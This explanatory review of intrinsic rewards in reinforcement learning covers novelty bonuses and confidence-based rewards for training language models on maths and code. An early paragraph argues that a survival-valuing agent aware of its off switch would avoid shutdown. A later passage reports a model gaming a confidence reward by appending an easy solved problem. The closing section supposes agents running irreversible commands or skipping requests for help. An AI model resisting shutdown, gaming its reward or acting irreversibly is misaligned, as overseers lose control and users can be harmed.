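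Berseth and colleagues point out that the choice of observations strongly influences what a surprise-minimising agent does. A humanoid that measures only its own joints gets no penalty for knocking over a bystander unless the collision disturbs its balance. With cameras, it might avoid the collision because the sight would be unusual, but it might also prefer a room with nobody in it. Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimisation could discourage unusual, unintended behaviour, though they leave this for future work.

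An agent that values its own survival can come into conflict with the people responsible for it. Under the maximum occupancy principle, permanent shutdown and starvation both leave an agent with no further choices. If the agent's model includes the off switch, it has the same reason to avoid being switched off as it has to avoid starving.

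## Language models trained on right answers: novelty and confidence as rewards

Novelty bonuses and surprise minimisation both have counterparts in the training of large language models. Some researchers who train these models to solve maths and coding problems reward unusual responses, while others reward responses the model is confident in. Two of these rewards use the same formula with opposite signs. Both kinds of reward have raised test scores, although the gains from rewarding confidence often didn't last.

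### One score for a whole solution

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. The model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so its first attempts are far from random.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code on test cases. The response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. This reward is sparse because it comes only at the end of the response. It is also a single score for the whole response, so a 0 after 50 lines of algebra doesn't show which line was wrong.

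A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the rewards. Attempt i gets the score

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight attempts is right, it scores 2.65 and the other seven score −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

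A model that solves a question 1% of the time gets at least one success in only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.99⁸). At a success rate of 0.1%, the share falls to 0.8%, so the model gets little signal from the questions it most needs to learn from.

### More right answers, fewer different ones

Training on correctness also makes a model's answers less varied. Researchers measure the effect with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves one question 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second question.

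In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared GRPO training with drawing the same number of responses from the original model. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. With GRPO, the models solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer of the training questions than the original models did through repeated sampling.

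As the model became more certain about the questions it could solve, it also gave fewer different answers to the ones it couldn't. This is surprising, because a question the model never answers correctly gives no training signal. If learning on one question didn't affect the others, the model would have kept answering the unsolved questions as it did before training.

### Counting final answers

A count bonus could restore some of this variety, but a model almost never writes the same long response twice, so nearly every response would count as new. In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried grouping similar responses and counting the responses in each group. Most responses fell into the same few groups, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty.

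Song and colleagues counted only final answers. Even with many attempts, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. Their bonus is

β min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. They applied it only to the reasoning, so the model couldn't earn it just by learning to write an unusual final answer.

With this bonus, the models solved more training questions but didn't reliably do better on test questions. As in the chain of states, one try is enough to learn whether an answer is right, because a maths checker always grades the same answer the same way. But the second try still earns 71% of the bonus for the first, and Song and colleagues suspect that repeating wrong answers hurt the models on new questions.

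They therefore tried two changes. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive amount the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. On the easier training set they used a constant of 1, so the "bonus" was never positive and worked purely as a penalty for repetition. The second change ignores past counts and penalises an attempt for each other attempt in the same group that gives the same answer:

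−(β/n) × (number of other attempts with the same answer)

where n is the group size. If five of eight attempts agree, each of the five loses 0.5β, while an attempt with a unique answer loses nothing.

The table gives results at the end of training on the harder of two main training sets, averaged over three runs and four sets of competition problems.

| Reward added to correctness | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
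|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 19.6% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 20.8% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 24.2% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 22.7% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The improvement in Llama's pass@1 is clear, but the differences in Qwen's pass@32 are about as large as the variation between runs. Part of the benefit comes from preventing a late decline. With GRPO alone, Llama's pass@32 peaked at 47.4% during training, higher than any method in the table achieved at the end.

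The researchers also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 attempts before training. The exploration rewards helped it solve more of these than GRPO did, and the advantage was larger than on the other training sets. But training on these questions did not meaningfully improve its performance on test questions with any method.

A theoretical result shows when counting answers should work. Suppose there are K possible lines of reasoning but only m possible answers. In the worst case, any algorithm may have to try a number of lines of reasoning proportional to K. If what it learns from one line of reasoning carries over to all others with the same answer, the total reward lost over T attempts grows only as √(mT log T). The proof assumes that this learning carries over completely after a single attempt, a much stronger condition than the experiments established.

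### Rewarding responses the model finds unlikely

Dai and colleagues replaced counting with the model's own estimate of how unusual a response is. For a response of T tokens, their measure of curiosity is

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t)

where p(token t) is the probability the model gave to that token when it wrote it. B is larger for responses the model considered unlikely. They add it to the task reward r, but with a cap:

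r + β min(|r|/κ, αB)

where κ sets the cap and α is a scaling factor. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, κ = 4 and β = 1. An unusual right answer can then earn up to 1.25, while an unusual wrong one earns at most −0.75. Being right is always better, but among wrong answers the model loses most for those it was confident about.

If all eight attempts are wrong, their bonuses can still differ, so the group still provides a training signal. That signal can steer the model away from confident mistakes, though it contains no information about the right answer. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn small differences in bonus into large differences in score.

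The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. Its average over four maths benchmarks was 48.2% with GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, but the average single-attempt score rose by only 2.5 points, which is less than one question in a set of 30.

The whole gain depended on reducing the bonus during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2%. Two schedules that reduced the bonus gradually gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and the best result came from keeping it strong early and then removing it abruptly. Intrinsic rewards in games and grids were similarly sensitive to the schedule.

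*CDE* also tests a version for PPO, which trains a separate value estimator. The researchers gave the estimator several outputs, trained each on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the model where the outputs disagreed. Disagreement among five models similarly helped agents ignore a noisy television. With 16 outputs, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two outputs gave almost no gain.

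The curiosity bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. In ordinary GRPO training, this difference was present early on but gradually disappeared, so the model's confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was right.

### Novelty in the model's internal states

Two responses can use different words for the same argument, or reach the same answer in different ways. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, therefore measured novelty inside the model. As it processes text, the model produces a long list of numbers for each token. They average these lists over a response to get a vector h, compress it, and compute

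bonus = β hᵀM⁻¹h, where M = cI + Σ h_j h_jᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, c is a small positive constant, and the sum runs over all responses in the group. M records which directions the group already covers. If N vectors of length 1 point in the same direction and all others are at right angles to it, each of the N earns β/(c + N), so the formula works like a count bonus that doesn't need exact matches. With c = 0.1, seven identical responses would earn 0.14β each, and an eighth at right angles to them would earn 0.91β.

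They first tested the measure without training. The model generated a large pool of responses, and the algorithm picked a varied selection for the checker. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four of five maths and coding tasks. The method reduces checking, but the model still has to generate the whole pool.

The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, probably because their internal states don't reliably reflect meaningful differences. The method also failed to help when the researchers made the model's word choices much more random. They suspect that incoherent responses look novel but are no more likely to be right, which is a version of the noisy television problem.

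The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the bonus added to the correctness reward. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts to match the success rate that GRPO reached with 256. With many attempts, GRPO training lowered the success rate below that of the untrained model, while the bonus preserved or improved it. With few attempts, the bonus helped little and sometimes slightly lowered the success rate, so it is most useful to people who can check many answers.

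Responses from the model trained with the bonus were also less probable under the original model than GRPO's. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was finding new behaviour instead of repeating what was already likely. An improbable response isn't necessarily evidence of a new skill, but together with the higher pass@k it is fairly good evidence of one. All three studies of novelty rewards trained models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the gain for larger models is uncertain.

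### Confidence in place of an answer key

Novelty bonuses are added to the correctness reward, but a second group of methods replaces it so that the model can train on questions that come without answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides the replacement rewards into those based on the model's certainty and those based on agreement between its attempts. The table gives common examples, where p_t is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step t.

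| Reward | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | Next-token probabilities far from equal |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) | Little uncertainty at each step |
| Response probability | (1/T) Σ log p(token t) | Responses the model considers likely |
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common answer, 0 for others | Agreement between attempts |

KL(U ‖ p_t) measures how far the model's probabilities, p_t, are from U, the distribution in which every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0 bits, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.62 bits, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.99 bits.

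The reward for response probability is exactly −B, where B is the curiosity bonus from *CDE*. The curiosity bonus is capped and works best if it disappears during training, whereas the reward for response probability is the model's only reward throughout training.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the reward. Most groups of attempts now give a signal even if every answer is wrong, because the attempts differ in confidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems without the solutions. GSM8K and MATH500 test maths, and the other two benchmarks test coding.

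| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On maths, rewarding the most common answer worked almost as well as rewarding the correct one, and Intuitor was slightly behind. Intuitor did better on code, although it had trained only on maths. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward covering the whole response and not just the result. They found that models trained this way began to reason in words before writing code.

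Training with Intuitor, which rewards a model's own confidence, raised a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Most of the gain probably came from learning to give a proper answer rather than from learning maths, because the model responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense before training.

### Better format, then worse answers

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of improvement. They trained several Qwen models on self-certainty and the two entropy-based rewards. Scores generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. They sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

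| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A test that requires the right format would show an improvement of 28 answers by update 20. In fact, the model solved two fewer problems than before but presented its answers correctly. By update 40 it was solving 30 fewer. (The paper gives a total of 235 right answers at that point, but its own breakdown adds up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

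Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, and they tend to appear where it is uncertain. A reward for certainty discourages these words, and in Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell by more than a third over 80 updates. At first the drop helps, because a model that keeps reconsidering may run out of space before it states an answer. Later the model settles on its first idea even when that idea is wrong. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't test what happens if the model keeps these words.

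The effect also depends on the starting model. Instruction-tuned models gained little because they were confident from the beginning. To check this, the researchers blended the weights of an ordinary model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with at most 15% of the tuned model improved clearly during training, while a blend with 20% improved little or not at all. Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on a large amount of maths, improved throughout.

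These results are less favourable than those for Intuitor, although both studies trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 problems and used self-certainty. Differences in training settings or format scoring may explain this. Zhao and colleagues also saw some versions of their method fail. When they used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to append an easy, already solved problem to its answers. Its confidence score rose and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model changed along with the model being trained. Minimising entropy led to a severe collapse in their tests too.

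### Why confidence rewards stop helping

According to He and colleagues, all these rewards eventually do the same thing: they strengthen whatever the model already prefers. A simplified calculation for majority voting shows how. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the original model. Under this penalty, the best policy gives answer a a probability proportional to

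p_original(a) × exp(r(a)/τ)

Suppose the most common answer starts with a probability of 40% and stays the most common during training. With τ = 0.2, its reward of 1 multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to 99%. This is a great improvement if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model now makes the same mistake almost every time.

The formula also explains the limits of correctness rewards, because an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. But a checker ensures that the answer gaining probability is correct, while a majority vote can reinforce a wrong one. The average result of training on majority votes therefore depends on how often the model's preferred answer is correct before training starts.

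He and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall with every reward of this kind they tested. They conclude that the starting model determines when the collapse comes, much more than engineering choices do. The different outcomes for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that training details can still matter in some cases.

They also found that the number of updates before a model collapses is a quick indicator of how much it would gain from training on correct answers. Confidence rewards remained useful on small, specialised sets of questions, where training did not collapse even if all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. A developer could use these rewards in a short round of training to adapt a model to the questions at hand.

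For longer training, He and colleagues recommend rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence but still need no human answers. One option is to have the model check its own solutions to problems that are easier to check than to solve, such as factorising a number, where multiplying the factors confirms the answer. In early tests, the model kept improving without the same collapse.

### A failed training run and a harmful agent

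When training collapses, the model gives worse answers. This is not in itself a catastrophe, because its developers can stop the run and return to an earlier copy. In the experiments above, a model writes a response, a program scores it, and nothing else depends on the result. None of these experiments measured whether a novelty or confidence reward changes how often a language-model agent takes harmful actions, such as deleting someone's files. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single responses, and they expect exploration to matter more in tasks with several steps.

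The results suggest two risks for such tasks. A novelty bonus could encourage an agent with access to a computer to try commands it has never used, including irreversible ones, much as rewards for coverage led simulated robots into dangerous areas. A confidence reward could interfere with safety methods in which an uncertain agent asks a person for help, because an agent that has become confident in its mistakes would not ask.

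On this second point, the curiosity bonus in *CDE* might help, since it kept the model less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. But that result comes from maths problems, where the model could not ask for help and the only consequence of a wrong answer was a lower reward.
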